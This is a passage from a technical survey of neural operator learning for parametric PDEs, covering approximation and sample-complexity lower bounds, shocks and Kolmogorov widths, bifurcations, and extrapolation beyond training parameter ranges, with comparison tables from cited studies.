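These theorems assume ReLU networks and apparently need not hold for other activation functions. Lanthaler discusses other researchers' result that networks with special "super-expressive" activation functions approximate any Lipschitz operator with a number of weights that grows only as a power of 1/ε. He resolves the apparent conflict by counting the bits needed to store the weights.

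The argument also works in ordinary dimensions. Suppose we place points 0.2 apart in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. There are six along each axis, which makes 6¹⁰ or about 60 million points. At each point, the function either has a hat of height 0.1 and slope 1 or stays at zero. Every combination gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1, and any two of these functions differ by 0.1 somewhere. A network within 1/30 of one function can't be within 1/30 of another, so the network must use different weights for each function. B bits can store at most 2ᴮ different settings of the weights, so a network that can approximate every function this closely requires at least 60 million bits, or about 7.6 megabytes. If we halve the error, we can place the points 0.1 apart, which raises the bound to about 3.2 gigabytes.

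When the inputs are functions, the number of well-separated points grows exponentially. For functions of d variables with s derivatives, Lanthaler proves that the number of bits is at least exp(c · ε^(−d/s)), whatever the activation function. Networks with super-expressive activations therefore use fewer weights only by storing more digits in each one. Lanthaler also proves an exponential bound for the average error over random inputs, so the difficulty isn't confined to rare inputs.

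A network that can represent every Lipschitz operator might need a lot of memory even if a smaller network could represent each operator individually. Lanthaler therefore shows that, in a precise topological sense, almost every Lipschitz operator is hard for any fixed sequence of growing architectures. For Fourier neural operators, he proves this in terms of the number of weights, if the magnitudes of the weights don't grow extremely fast with network size.

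### How many samples any method needs

The bounds on network size don't involve training data. Adcock, Maier and Parhi study how accurately an operator can be learned from a given amount of data, with no limit on network size or computing time. They measure this by the minimax risk, the smallest average error that any method can guarantee for every operator in a class, given m noisy samples. The method may choose the training inputs.

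For Lipschitz functions of d variables, the minimax risk falls as m^(−1/(2+d)). Halving it takes 8 times as many samples with one variable and 4,096 times as many with ten. An operator that acts on functions has infinitely many input directions, and the class of Lipschitz operators includes Lipschitz functions of any d of them. Apart from constant factors, the risk therefore can't fall faster than m^(−1/(2+d)) for any d. Since d can be arbitrarily large, the risk can't fall as any fixed power of m.

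The exact rate depends on how quickly the variance of the inputs falls from one direction to the next. If the variance in direction i is exp(−i), Adcock and colleagues prove that the risk behaves like

C₁ · exp(−C₂ · √(log m)),

with a fixed noise level. To square the error, log m must become four times as large. If C₁ = 1 and 1,000 samples give an error of 0.1, an error of 0.01 takes 10¹² samples. If the variance falls only as i^(−τ), their upper and lower bounds don't match, but they expect a rate of (log m)^(−τ/2). For τ = 2, halving the error would then mean squaring the number of samples.

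Requiring the operators to have any finite number of derivatives doesn't restore a power of m. For inputs whose variance falls exponentially, it changes only the constants in the formula.

These lower bounds weaken as the noise decreases and give no limit for exact data. The counting argument requires no noise, so it still applies to solutions from a numerical solver, which are often almost exact.

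### The theory-to-practice gap

Perhaps a map that small networks can represent well also needs few samples. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, show that this isn't generally true, even with exact data. They consider all functions that ReLU networks with n weights can approximate to within n^(−k), for every n. A large k means that small networks are very accurate. If the error is measured as the q-th root of the mean q-th power, then N samples of a function of d variables guarantee at best an error of about

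N^(−(1/q + 1/d)),

however large k is. For operators between function spaces, the exponent is at most 1/q. With the root-mean-square error, q is 2, so halving the guaranteed error takes at least four times as many samples. For the largest error over all inputs, no fixed power of N is possible.

A rough calculation gives the same exponents. N samples leave gaps that are each about N^(−1/d) wide and fill about 1/N of the volume. A ReLU network with few weights can produce a hat of slope 1 that fits inside one gap, so the samples cannot distinguish it from zero. The hat's height is about N^(−1/d), and because it covers only about 1/N of the volume, taking the L^q norm contributes a further factor of N^(−1/q).

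The slope of the hat is only 1, however many samples there are, so a bias towards low Lipschitz constants can't rule out a true map with such a hat. A network biased towards flat functions would miss it. Grohs and colleagues conclude that the limit on learning operators comes from the information in the samples rather than from what networks can represent.

### Structure that escapes the bounds

These lower bounds concern the hardest or the typical member of a large class. The diffusion map belongs to this class because it is Lipschitz as long as the coefficients stay above α, but it is far from typical. Its power series connects its values across a whole neighbourhood, whereas a map made of independent hats has unrelated values in different small regions. The bounds show that a proof of efficient learning must use more about an equation than a Lipschitz constant or a finite number of derivatives,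 but they don't predict that diffusion will be hard to learn.

Holomorphy and linearity are two such properties. For other equations, researchers have proved that a network can copy the steps of an efficient numerical solver. Lanthaler and Stuart point out that there is no general description of all the operators that networks can approximate efficiently.

Some equations lack the strongest of these properties. Adcock and colleagues mention obstacle problems, such as finding the shape of a membrane that rests on a solid object. The solution is a Lipschitz function of the load but generally not a differentiable one, because it has a kink where the membrane touches or leaves the object, like min(τ, 1) in the generator example. The equation determines where these kinks occur, so the worst-case bounds may still be too pessimistic.

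Lanthaler and Stuart use a different kind of structure for Hamilton–Jacobi equations, which describe quantities such as the arrival time of a wave. The parameter is the function u at time zero, and the solution is u at a later time. In one dimension, a simple case is

∂u/∂t + ½(∂u/∂x)² = 0.

If the initial function has value u and slope p at a point x, the solution carries this information along a straight line called a characteristic. After time t, the point has moved to x + pt, the slope is still p, and the value is u + p²t/2. Because this rule is the same for every initial function, a network needs to learn only how three numbers change, instead of a map on an infinite-dimensional space.

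Their architecture, HJ-Net, applies such a network to many points of the initial function and then reconstructs the solution from the scattered results. They prove that, for a fixed and moderate number of space dimensions, the required number of weights grows only as a power of 1/ε. The proof covers short times, before any characteristics cross. In the example, the points that start at x = 0 and x = 1, with slopes 1 and 0, reach the same place at t = 1 with different slopes, so a smooth solution can't continue beyond that time.

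## Moving fronts and bifurcations

When the characteristics of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation cross, the solution u gets a kink and its slope jumps. The slope p = ∂u/∂x obeys Burgers' equation without viscosity,

∂p/∂t + p ∂p/∂x = 0,

and such a jump in p is a shock. Changing the initial data usually moves the shock. Whether the solution map is smooth then depends on how we measure the distance between two solutions.

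### The distance between two steps

Let S(τ) be the step function that equals 1 to the left of τ and 0 to the right. If we move the step by δ, the old and new functions differ by 1 on an interval of length δ and agree everywhere else.

| Norm | What it measures | Distance | For δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Area between the two graphs | δ | 0.01 |
| L2 | Square root of the integral of the squared difference | √δ | 0.1 |
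| Maximum | Largest difference at any point | 1 | 1 |

In L1, the map has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In L2, it is continuous but infinitely steep at every τ, like the map from a disc's radius to the temperature gradient in the diffusion equation. In the maximum norm, it jumps at every τ. The error bound based on the distance to the nearest training parameter therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant L only in L1.

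Suppose we know the unit steps at 0.4 and 0.6 and want the one at 0.5. Their average is a staircase, with height 0.5 between 0.4 and 0.6. Its L1 error is 0.1, the same as the error from reusing either known step. Linear interpolation doesn't reduce the error here because, even in L1, the map is Lipschitz but not differentiable. Welper (2015), in *Transformed snapshot interpolation*, shows the same "staircasing" when a polynomial combines three known solutions with a moving jump.

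A squared-error loss can produce staircases too. If the front is at 0.4 with 60 per cent probability and at 0.6 with 40 per cent, and the network's inputs don't distinguish the two cases, the prediction that minimises expected squared error has a plateau of height 0.4 between the two positions, whereas a sharp step at 0.4 minimises expected absolute error.

Other ways of measuring the solution make the map smoother. The area under the step between 0 and 1 is τ. If a pulse of fixed size moves by δ, the Wasserstein distance between its old and new positions is δ for any δ, because it measures how far the mass has to travel. The L1 distance stops growing once the two pulses no longer overlap. Hesthaven, Peherstorfer and Unger (2026), in *Nonlinear model reduction for transport-dominated problems*, suggest that the Wasserstein distance may give insights that the standard norms miss.

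Viscosity also helps because it spreads a shock over some width w, so the solution at a fixed point changes by at most about 1/w per unit of τ. Hao (2026), in *Quantitative Sobolev Approximation Bounds for Neural Operators*, trained FNOs on Burgers' equation with a viscosity of 0.01. The best ones reached test errors of order 10⁻⁷, in a norm that includes the slope of the solution. This was an easy case, however, because the initial functions were small. The networks predicted the solution at t = 1, and even without viscosity, a single sine wave within Hao's size limit would not form a shock before about t = 2.4. The error fell roughly as the number of weights to the power −0.19, so doubling that number cut it by only about 12 per cent. Hao attributes the accuracy mainly to optimisation and architecture.

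### Too many fixed shapes

Many fast approximations combine a few fixed shapes φ₁, …, φₙ, using different coefficients for each parameter. The Kolmogorov n-width is the smallest worst-case error that any choice of n shapes can achieve:

dₙ = minimum over shapes φᵢ of [ maximum over τ of ( minimum over coefficients cᵢ of |S(τ) − Σ cᵢφᵢ| ) ].

For the rod with constant conductivity, every solution is a multiple of the same parabola, so one shape is enough to represent them all. For a broad class of diffusion-type equations with Q separately varying terms, Ohlberger and Rave (2015), in *Reduced Basis Methods*, prove that the width is at most C·exp(−c·n^(1/Q)). Their proof uses the power series that a holomorphic solution map has near every parameter. *On the Optimality of Reduced-Order Models for Band Structure Computations* (2026) states the general principle that the width falls faster when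 the solution depends more smoothly on the parameter.

A moving step has only one parameter, but its L2 width falls no faster than 1/√n. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 2n equal parts, the steps at neighbouring division points differ by a box of width 1/(2n) and height 1, whose L2 size is 1/√(2n). The 2n boxes don't overlap, so they are orthogonal, and n shapes can capture on average at most half of their squared size. The error for at least one box is therefore 1/(2√n) or more. That box is the difference of two steps, so the error for one of them is at least 1/(4√n).

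An L2 error of 0.01 for every position of the step thus requires at least 625 shapes, and an error of 0.001 requires at least 62,500. This limit holds for any choice of coefficients. *Decay of the Kolmogorov N-width for wave problems* (2019) proves that the width decays just as slowly for the wave equation.

Smoother shapes are easier to represent, but a narrow one still needs many basis functions. Hesthaven and colleagues moved a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of 0.015 across a grid of 1,024 points. They needed at least 150 basis functions to reproduce the data to machine precision, about ten times as many as for a diffusion problem.

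For each target parameter, Welper's method stretches or shifts the coordinates of the known solutions until their jumps are where the target's jump should be, and then combines them. The aligned solutions can depend smoothly on the parameter even though the original ones do not, so polynomial interpolation works well again. For a single step, a shift is enough. Alignment errors have little effect in L1, where misplacing a step of height 1 by 0.01 gives an error of only 0.01.

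### DeepONets and Fourier neural operators

A DeepONet also combines fixed shapes, because the p basis functions from its trunk network are the same for every input. Lanthaler, Hadorn and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear Reconstruction for Operator Learning of PDEs with Discontinuities*, call this linear reconstruction and use an earlier result about its limits. If λⱼ is the variance of the true solutions along their j-th principal direction, the root-mean-square error is at least

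√(λₚ₊₁ + λₚ₊₂ + λₚ₊₃ + …).

They apply this bound to the advection equation, which moves a function at constant speed without changing its shape. The inputs are box-shaped waves of random height, width and position. The variances fall no faster than 1/j², so the sum under the root is at least of order 1/p. The L2 error is then at least of order 1/√p, and they use this to derive an L1 error of at least order 1/p.

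The advection map is linear and preserves the distance between any two functions, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 in all three norms in the table. The Poisson map is also linear, but it shrinks high-frequency waves so strongly that a few basis functions capture most of the output. Advection leaves the amplitude of these waves unchanged. A small Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't guarantee that a DeepONet can represent a map efficiently.

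Lanthaler and colleagues propose a shift-DeepONet, in which additional networks stretch and shift each basis function tₖ according to the input u:

prediction at x = Σ cₖ(u) · tₖ(aₖ(u)·x + gₖ(u)).

Shift-DeepONet resembles Welper's alignment, but it learns the shifts from data. For box waves, a shift-DeepONet with a fixed number of basis functions can reach an error of ε with about 1/ε weights, whereas a DeepONet needs at least about 1/ε². An FNO needs only about (log(1/ε))² weights, even if its Fourier layers keep just the constant and the lowest-frequency wave.

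A simple formula shows how a slow wave can produce a sharp edge. Take cos(x − ξ), where ξ is the position of the box, and apply ReLUs at each point:

max(0, s·cos(x − ξ)) − max(0, s·cos(x − ξ) − 1).

The result is 0 where the cosine is negative and 1 where it is above 1/s, so it is a box with edges about 1/s wide. When ξ changes by δ, the value at a point near an edge can change by about sδ, but the L1 change is at most 2δ for every s. A bias towards small pointwise slopes would therefore blur the edges, but a bias towards small L1 changes would not.

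Lanthaler and colleagues prove similar results for Burgers' equation, where the inputs are randomly positioned sine waves and the output is the solution at a time after shocks have formed. The inputs are smooth, so the difficulty comes entirely from the jumps in the output.

The comparison covers five architectures, each with its best settings from a grid search. The advection inputs were box waves, and the Burgers inputs were random smooth functions. The other two tests used the Euler equations for gases. In the shock tube test, a gas starts with different densities and pressures on either side of a jump, and in the two-dimensional test it starts with different states in four quadrants. The table gives the median relative L1 error on 128 test examples.

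| Problem | ResNet | Convolutional network | DeepONet | Shift-DeepONet | FNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advection | 14.8% | 11.6% | 7.95% | 2.76% | 0.71% |
| Burgers | 20.16% | 23.23% | 28.5% | 7.83% | 1.57% |
| Euler, shock tube | 4.47% | 8.83% | 4.22% | 2.76% | 1.56% |
| Euler, two dimensions | 2.6% | 0.19% | 0.89% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The ranking of the last three columns fits the theory, and on Burgers' equation the FNO's error was 18 times smaller than the DeepONet's. But avoiding linear reconstruction doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The convolutional network isn't restricted to a few fixed shapes either, and it did worse than the DeepONet on two of the four problems.

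Shift-DeepONet had its largest error on Burgers' equation. The smooth initial functions in this test develop many shocks, and no continuous stretching of the coordinates can align a solution with three jumps to one with four. This may explain the large error, but Lanthaler and colleagues did not test that explanation. Their theorems cover only what the networks can represent, not training or generalisation.

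### Work on fronts since 2022

Later work has not overturned these results, but it makes more cautious claims about what nonlinear reconstruction achieves in practice. *LGNO* (2026) points out that an FNO's ability to represent jumps doesn't guarantee good performance. Its model combines an FNO for large-scale behaviour with a convolutional branch that sharpens local features, and predicts one time step at a time.

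*Smooth Piecewise Cutting for Neural Operator to Handle Discontinuities and Sharp Transitions* (2026) reviews several DeepONet variants whose basis functions depend on the input. These variants still produce continuous functions, so they have trouble with true jumps. How much this matters again depends on the norm. If a centred linear ramp of width w replaces a step of height 1, the L1 error is only w/4, but the maximum error is 0.5 however narrow the ramp is.

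The grid also affects the measured error. On a grid with spacing 0.01, a front misplaced by 0.002 often falls between the same two grid points as the true front, so the error goes undetected. *Solving hyperbolic conservation laws and learning solution operators using integral-potential dual residuals* (2026) therefore says that comparisons should account for the grid near discontinuities and for how well the baseline methods were implemented. Lanthaler and colleagues suggest that a coarser grid may have contributed to the low errors in their two-dimensional test.

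### Where solutions branch

Changing the parameter can also change the number of solutions. The equation y³ = τy has only the solution y = 0 when τ is negative or zero, but has three when τ is positive: 0, √τ and −√τ. This is a pitchfork bifurcation. *Bifurcation Curve Detection with Deflation for Multiparametric PDEs* (Kumar, Pichi and Rozza, 2026) contrasts it with the saddle-node bifurcation, where two solutions merge and none exists beyond that point. The two voltages in the battery example merge in this way.

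We can find the slope of a branch by differentiating F(y, τ) = y³ − τy = 0 with respect to τ:

dy/dτ = y/(3y² − τ).

On the branch y = √τ, the derivative dy/dτ equals 1/(2√τ), which grows without limit as τ approaches zero. The denominator is the derivative of F with respect to y, and it vanishes at the bifurcation. The Lipschitz constant of the branch is 5 for τ from 0.01 to 1, and 50 for τ from 0.0001 to 1. Jore and Liu use √τ on 0 < τ ≤ 1 as an example of a function that is only locally Lipschitz.

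A different norm can't remove this steepness, because y is a single number. A different output can, since y² equals τ on this branch.

If the training parameters start at zero and are h apart, a straight line between the first two has an error of up to √h/4. With eleven evenly spaced parameters from 0 to 1, the largest error is 0.079, and halving it takes four times as many intervals. If we place the same number of parameters at 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and so on up to 1, the largest error falls to 0.025.

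The infinite slope is much less harmful than a jump, because a steeper network can make the largest error as small as we like. A function with Lipschitz constant K can follow √τ to within 1/(8K), which is 0.0125 for K = 10.

Hao and Zheng (2021), in *Learn Bifurcations of Nonlinear Parametric Systems via Equation-Driven Neural Networks*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,600 points of the branch √τ, for τ between 0 and 2. They located the bifurcation by searching for the τ at which the network's output satisfied y² = τ and the derivative of y² − τ with respect to y was zero. The error in the location fell from 0.097 with 20 hidden units to 0.010 with 320. Locating a bifurcation is harder than predicting the solution. Their theorem bounds the squared error in the location by terms that include the network's error in y, so an error of 0.0001 in y could allow an error of order 0.01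 in τ.

### A jet that attaches to a wall

*An Artificial Neural Network Approach to Bifurcating Phenomena in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Pichi, Ballarin and colleagues, 2021) studies a fluid that enters a wide channel through a narrow inlet. At high viscosity, the jet flows straight down the middle. Below a viscosity of about 0.96, this symmetric flow still exists but is unstable, and two stable flows appear, one with the jet attached to the upper wall and the other with it attached to the lower wall.

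They used only solutions with the jet at the lower wall, since otherwise the network would have to give different answers for the same viscosity. Training on jets at both walls could produce what *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) calls an "unphysical average", like the averaged voltage in the battery example. For y³ = τy, the average of √τ and −√τ is 0, which is a solution but an unstable one if y evolves by dy/dt = τy − y³. The average of two mirrored jets is also symmetric, but it generally isn't a solution, because the flow equations are nonlinear.

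Pichi and colleagues first computed basis functions from the known flows, 11 for the velocity and 9 for the pressure. They then trained a small network for each field to predict the coefficients from the viscosity. The data covered 324 evenly spaced viscosities from 0.5 to 2, about 0.005 apart, and a sixth of them were reserved for validation. For comparison, they solved the flow equations directly using the same basis functions. In a harder test, they also varied the width of the inlet, which moves the bifurcation, and used 50 basis functions for the velocity. The table gives relative errors in the velocity.

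| Test | Network, mean | Network, maximum | Direct solution, mean | Direct solution, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viscosity only | 0.51% | 2.10% | 0.12% | 2.58% |
| Viscosity and inlet width | 1.18% | 6.25% | 1.30% | 75.54% |

The errors of both methods can peak near the bifurcation, but in the first test the network's maximum error was only about four times its mean. Such a small ratio is plausible for a branch that is steep but continuous, especially with such closely spaced training data. In the harder test, the direct method failed near the bifurcation because its nonlinear solver didn't converge. The network can't fail this way because it has no equation to solve at that stage.

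Pichi and colleagues also used the network's coefficients to locate the bifurcation. They looked for the viscosity at which the coefficients bend most sharply and found the critical values with a relative error of about 1 per cent. The network evidently did not smooth the coefficients enough to hide the bend.

### Following several branches

Classical solvers can trace all the branches they find, and Kumar and colleagues combine two techniques to do this. Deflation changes the equation so that the solver can't return to a known solution. For y³ − τy = 0, for example, dividing by y removes the solution y = 0 and leaves y² − τ = 0. Arclength continuation treats τ as an additional unknown and moves a chosen distance along the branch. This avoids the infinite slope at τ = 0, because τ = y² is a smooth function of y. Their method can trace bifurcation curves in two parameters and surfaces in three.

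Neural methods can learn the solver's steps instead. Newton's method, the usual solver, divides by the derivative that vanishes at a bifurcation, so it can become unstable nearby. *An overview of machine learning-enhanced iterative methods* (2026) describes a neural operator that predicts Newton steps. It learns partly from examples and partly from the requirement that each step satisfy the linearised equation. Different starting points lead to different solutions, including some absent from the training data.

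A step doesn't have to be steep even when the branch is. The update

y → y + 0.1(τy − y³)

changes by only 0.1|y| per unit of τ, yet for starts between 0 and 1 it leads to √τ, and for starts between −1 and 0 it leads to −√τ. The price is slow convergence. Near a branch, each step removes a fraction 0.2τ of the remaining distance, which is 20 per cent at τ = 1 but only 0.2 per cent at τ = 0.01. Halving the distance then takes about 350 steps. After any fixed number of steps the slope in τ is finite, and it becomes infinite only in the limit.

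Chang, Yin and Hao (2026), in *PatternFormer*, predict the whole set of solutions at once. They adapted a pretrained language model to produce a sequence of compressed solutions, ordered by size, and to stop when the set is complete. One test used the equation

−u″ + u⁴ − τu² = 0, with u′(0) = 0 and u(1) = 0,

which has one nonzero solution at τ = 1.62 and seven at τ = 17.81. The median relative L2 error was 2.3 per cent. Starting from these predictions, Newton's method typically needed three iterations to reduce the error to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and it converged for 99.9 per cent of the test parameters. The model also reproduced the saddle-node bifurcations near τ = 4 and τ = 16, where new pairs of solutions appear.

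Ordering by size gives each solution a fixed place in the sequence only while the sizes stay distinct. The solutions √τ and −√τ have the same size, so this rule doesn't determine their order. If the sizes of two branches cross, the solutions swap places and the target sequence jumps.

The Gray–Scott equations describe patterns formed by two reacting chemicals, and nobody knows how many solutions they have. Chang and colleagues therefore had the model generate a fixed number of candidates and refined them with a solver. This gave an average of 2.9 distinct patterns per parameter, compared with 0.91 for a solver with random starting points. Adding noise to the compressed solutions and running the model several times raised the average to 8.4. At one parameter they found 63 patterns, only two of which were in the reference data.

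## Fluid flow and waves outside the training range

Suppose we train a network on the jet flows of Pichi and colleagues, but only at viscosities between 1 and 2, so that all the training solutions are symmetric. A smooth fit would predict symmetric flow even below about 0.96, where the stable jets attach to a wall.

### Many smooth continuations

Even without a critical value, smoothness constrains a map only loosely beyond the data. Suppose we know the map's exact value and slope at the end of the training range, and its second derivative is at most 2 in absolute value. At a distance d beyond the end, the map can lie anywhere within d² of the straight line that continues it, which is 0.25 for d = 0.5. Between exact training values 0.1 apart, the same assumption limited the error to 0.0025. *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning via Optimal Approximation* (2024) constructs ReLU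 networks that are at least as regular as their targets, but their error bound still contains a term that grows with the distance from the training region.

The problem remains even when the solution map is much smoother. In the diffusion example, a polynomial through five solutions predicted the rod's peak temperature to within 0.03 per cent for conductivities from 1 to 2. Its error is 11 per cent at a conductivity of 2.5, 100 per cent at 3 and about 1,400 per cent at 4. Continuing the true curve in a straight line from 2 instead gives an error of 25 per cent at 3 and a predicted peak of zero at 4.

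ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines. In a two-layer network with one input, the graph is straight beyond the outermost kink. Xu and colleagues (2021), as summarised in *Exactness at Inference* (2026), proved that trained ReLU networks converge to linear functions along any direction from the origin. They therefore fail to extrapolate most nonlinear targets, but they can learn linear ones if the training data are diverse enough.

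*A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) shows that very wide ReLU networks can extrapolate quadratically to inputs close to the origin, so the choice of zero on the parameter's scale matters here too. A GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, becomes linear on one side and flat on the other, but the GELU network measured in *Exactness at Inference* diverged on both sides, probably because such a network contains units facing both ways. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that in very wide networks, one layer that rescales its values to a standard size is enough to keep extrapolation stable.

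A stable prediction can still be useless. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that predictions for unfamiliar inputs often drift towards a constant. It proposes that this happens because trained layers respond to only a few directions. Unfamiliar inputs lie mostly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks before it reaches the last layer. For a solution map, the constant would be something like the average training solution. Such a prediction is as smooth as possible, with a Lipschitz constant of zero, because it does not change with the parameter.

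### Ten times the Reynolds number

The Reynolds number of a flow measures the strength of inertia relative to viscosity. At higher Reynolds numbers, viscosity damps small eddies less, so the flow develops finer detail. Shi (2026), in *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, trained networks on simulations of two-dimensional flow at a Reynolds number of about 1,000 and tested them at about 10,000 and 100,000. Only the viscosity changed, from 0.001 to 0.0001 and 0.00001.

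Each network receives ten successive images of the vorticity, the local rate of rotation, and predicts the next image. Its prediction then becomes the latest input image, and the process repeats until the network has predicted ten images. One network is a U-Net, which processes the image at several resolutions and has skip connections that carry fine detail directly to later layers.

Shi compared the networks with methods that learn no dynamics. Persistence repeats the last known image. The copying method searches a database of flows at Reynolds number 1,000 for the most similar image and copies the one that followed it. The relay methods also search for a similar state, but add the change that followed it to the current image. They compare states using either 36 principal components or 64 numbers from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The table gives the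 mean relative L2 error as a percentage.

| Method | Reynolds number 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | – | 61.08 | 64.93 |
| Local convolutional network | 1.32 | 48.84 | – |
| FNO | 1.11 | 46.68 | 63.08 |
| Relay, principal components | – | 41.77 | – |
| Copying nearest neighbours | – | 41.01 | – |
| Relay, autoencoder | – | 38.34 | 65.65 |
| U-Net | 3.00 | 34.72 | 58.85 |

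The FNO had the lowest error within the training range, but at Reynolds number 10,000 it did worse than copying old flows. The U-Net's error was almost three times the FNO's within the training range, but it was the lowest at both higher Reynolds numbers. The local convolutional network, which has no skip connections, fit well within the training range, but this did not help it at 10,000.

Fitting the training flow more closely didn't help either. In one run, Shi trained the U-Net for 50 epochs instead of ten, which cut its error within the training range from 3.32 to 1.47 per cent but left its error at Reynolds number 10,000 at 33.86 per cent. Enlarging the autoencoder relay's database from 100 to 4,000 simulations at the training Reynolds number lowered the error only from 39.79 to 38.30 per cent.

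The training settings mattered somewhat more. With batches of 32 examples and no penalty on large weights, the U-Net's error at 10,000 was 37.12 per cent, compared with 33.86 per cent for batches of 64 and a small penalty. Regularisation may explain part of this difference, but the number of training steps also changed. The gap between the FNO and the U-Net without the penalty was almost ten percentage points, so the architecture probably had a larger effect.

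Shi then used the true solutions to find out where the autoencoder relay's error came from. When the relay searched its database with the true current state instead of its own prediction, the error fell from 38.34 to 26.49 per cent, so accumulated drift accounts for about 12 percentage points. The borrowed changes were also too small, on average 41 per cent of the size of the true ones. Doubling them lowered the error to 24.27 per cent, and giving each one its true size lowered it to 23.32 per cent.

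Much of the remaining error is in the direction of the borrowed change. With the true state as a guide, the borrowed and true changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.84. At that similarity, a borrowed change of exactly the right size would still miss the true change by about 57 per cent of that size. These tests concern the relay, but the FNO's error wasn't only one of size either, since the best possible rescaling of its output lowered the error only to 46.41 per cent.

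### Why smoothness in the viscosity could not help

The networks in this experiment map past images to the next image. The viscosity is not an input, so there is no Lipschitz constant in the viscosity for training to keep small. Adding the viscosity as an input would not have helped, because it has the same value in every training example. A constant input acts only as an offset, and the data don't determine how the prediction should change with it.

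The networks instead learn the effects of one particular viscosity. For a wave with ten full periods across a domain of length 1, viscosity alone reduces the height to 2 per cent of its initial value in one unit of time at a viscosity of 0.001, but only to 67 per cent at 0.0001. A network trained only on the faster decay will tend to remove too much detail, and the FNO's predictions at Reynolds number 10,000 were visibly too smooth. But every method had higher relative errors in the large-scale waves than in the small-scale ones, so neither excessive damping nor spectral bias can fully explain the errors.

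Ten past images contain some information about the viscosity, because they show how quickly fine detail fades. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* calls inferring a parameter from past states an ill-posed inverse problem. It also proves that a network given only the initial state can't represent a whole family of equations, since the same initial state leads to different solutions for different parameters.

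### Networks that receive the parameter

Mou, Lu and Lin (2026), in *Neural-POD*, trained a network that takes viscosity as input and outputs basis functions for Burgers' equation. The training viscosities ranged from 0.005 to 0.01, and they tested the network at 0.004, a fifth of the range's width below its lower end. The first three predicted basis functions remained consistent with those computed from true solutions at 0.004, but they show this comparison in a plot and give no numerical error for it.

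In a separate test, Mou and colleagues solved the equation with six predicted basis functions. The L2 error was 0.085 at a viscosity of 0.005, which they class as outside the training distribution. It was 0.135 at 0.0025, which they class as inside, and 0.177 at 0.002, where they had training solutions. Higher viscosity makes the moving front wider and easier to represent, so the error depends on the direction of extrapolation as well as the distance.

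Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PDE-JEPA*, also control how the parameters enter the network. An encoder, which doesn't receive the parameters, compresses the state of the system into a list of numbers q. The model then predicts how q changes:

dq/dt = C(q) + r₁D₁(q) + r₂D₂(q) + …,

where C and the Dⱼ are trained and each rⱼ is a rescaled parameter. For a given state, the rate of change is linear in the parameters. Many equations have this form. In the equation for vorticity, for example, the viscosity multiplies a single term.

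A linear rule can extrapolate correctly even when the solution is nonlinear in the parameter. Suppose the height y of a wave starts at 1 and obeys dy/dt = −τy, so that its height at t = 1 is exp(−τ). If we know the heights for τ between 1 and 2 and continue the curve in a straight line from τ = 2, we predict −0.14 at τ = 4, but the true height is 0.018. If we instead learn the rate of change, which is linear in τ at any given height, continuing it in a straight line is exact, and solving the equation gives the correct height.

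The table shows results on five benchmarks, one of which has separate tests for viscosity and forcing. Errors are mean relative L2, in per cent. The last column gives the lowest error outside the training distribution among the competing models.

| Benchmark and parameter | Training values | Test values | Error, training values | Error, test values | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined equation, nonlinear transport | 0 to 1 | 1.07 to 1.76 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
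| Damped waves, speed | 100 to 500 | 500 to 550 | 11.4 | 15.7 | 61.0 |
| Damped waves, damping | 0 to 50 | 50 to 60 | (same test) | (same test) | (same test) |
| Unforced flow, viscosity | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 3.5 | 28.8 | 32.0 |
| Gray–Scott, feed rate | 0.023 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.0467 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 8.3 |
| Gray–Scott, removal rate | 0.059 to 0.064 | 0.057 to 0.059 | (same test) | (same test) | (same test) |
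| Forced flow, viscosity | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.00002 to 0.009 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Forced flow, forcing frequency | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 0.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

The viscosity test for forced flow is mostly interpolation. Tan and colleagues list 900 test trajectories with viscosities between the training values and 510 with viscosities above them.

Distance from the training range doesn't predict the error unless it is measured on a suitable scale. The test for the combined equation went beyond the training range by up to 76 per cent of the range's width, but the error hardly changed. The test for unforced flow used viscosities below the training range by at most 11 per cent of its width, and the error rose eightfold. On a logarithmic scale, the unforced flow test goes much further outside the range, because its viscosities are 10 to 100 times smaller than any in the training set.

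The model without the linear structure also receives the parameters but can combine them with the state in any way. Adding the structure lowered the error for unforced flow by 15 per cent inside the training range and 27 per cent outside it. For damped waves the reductions were 20 and 51 per cent. The structure gave little advantage over the best competitor when the forcing frequency changed. That frequency appears inside a sine and a cosine, so the equation isn't linear in it.

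Giving a model the equation's parameters does not ensure accurate predictions outside the training range. UniSolver, a competing model that takes these parameters as inputs, had an error of 40 per cent for damped waves inside the range and 100 per cent outside it, the same error as predicting zero everywhere.

The error rose to 28.8 per cent even though the equation for unforced flow is exactly linear in the viscosity. A likely reason is that weakly damped flows contain fine detail that was absent from the training data for C and D₁. Errors also grow faster in these flows. In an additional experiment with a related model, Tan and colleagues disturbed q slightly and measured the effect after 29 steps. The disturbance typically grew by a factor of 1.3 at the training viscosities and 15.5 at the lowest ones. Training the viscosity term with extra supervision reduced the larger factor to 6.4,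 but lowered the final error by only about 6 per cent.

Smoother predictions were also not reliably better. For unforced flow, the structured model's path through the space of q was smoother than the true path, while for damped waves the two were almost equally smooth. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model's path should match the true path, however smooth the true path is.

### Examples from the new equation

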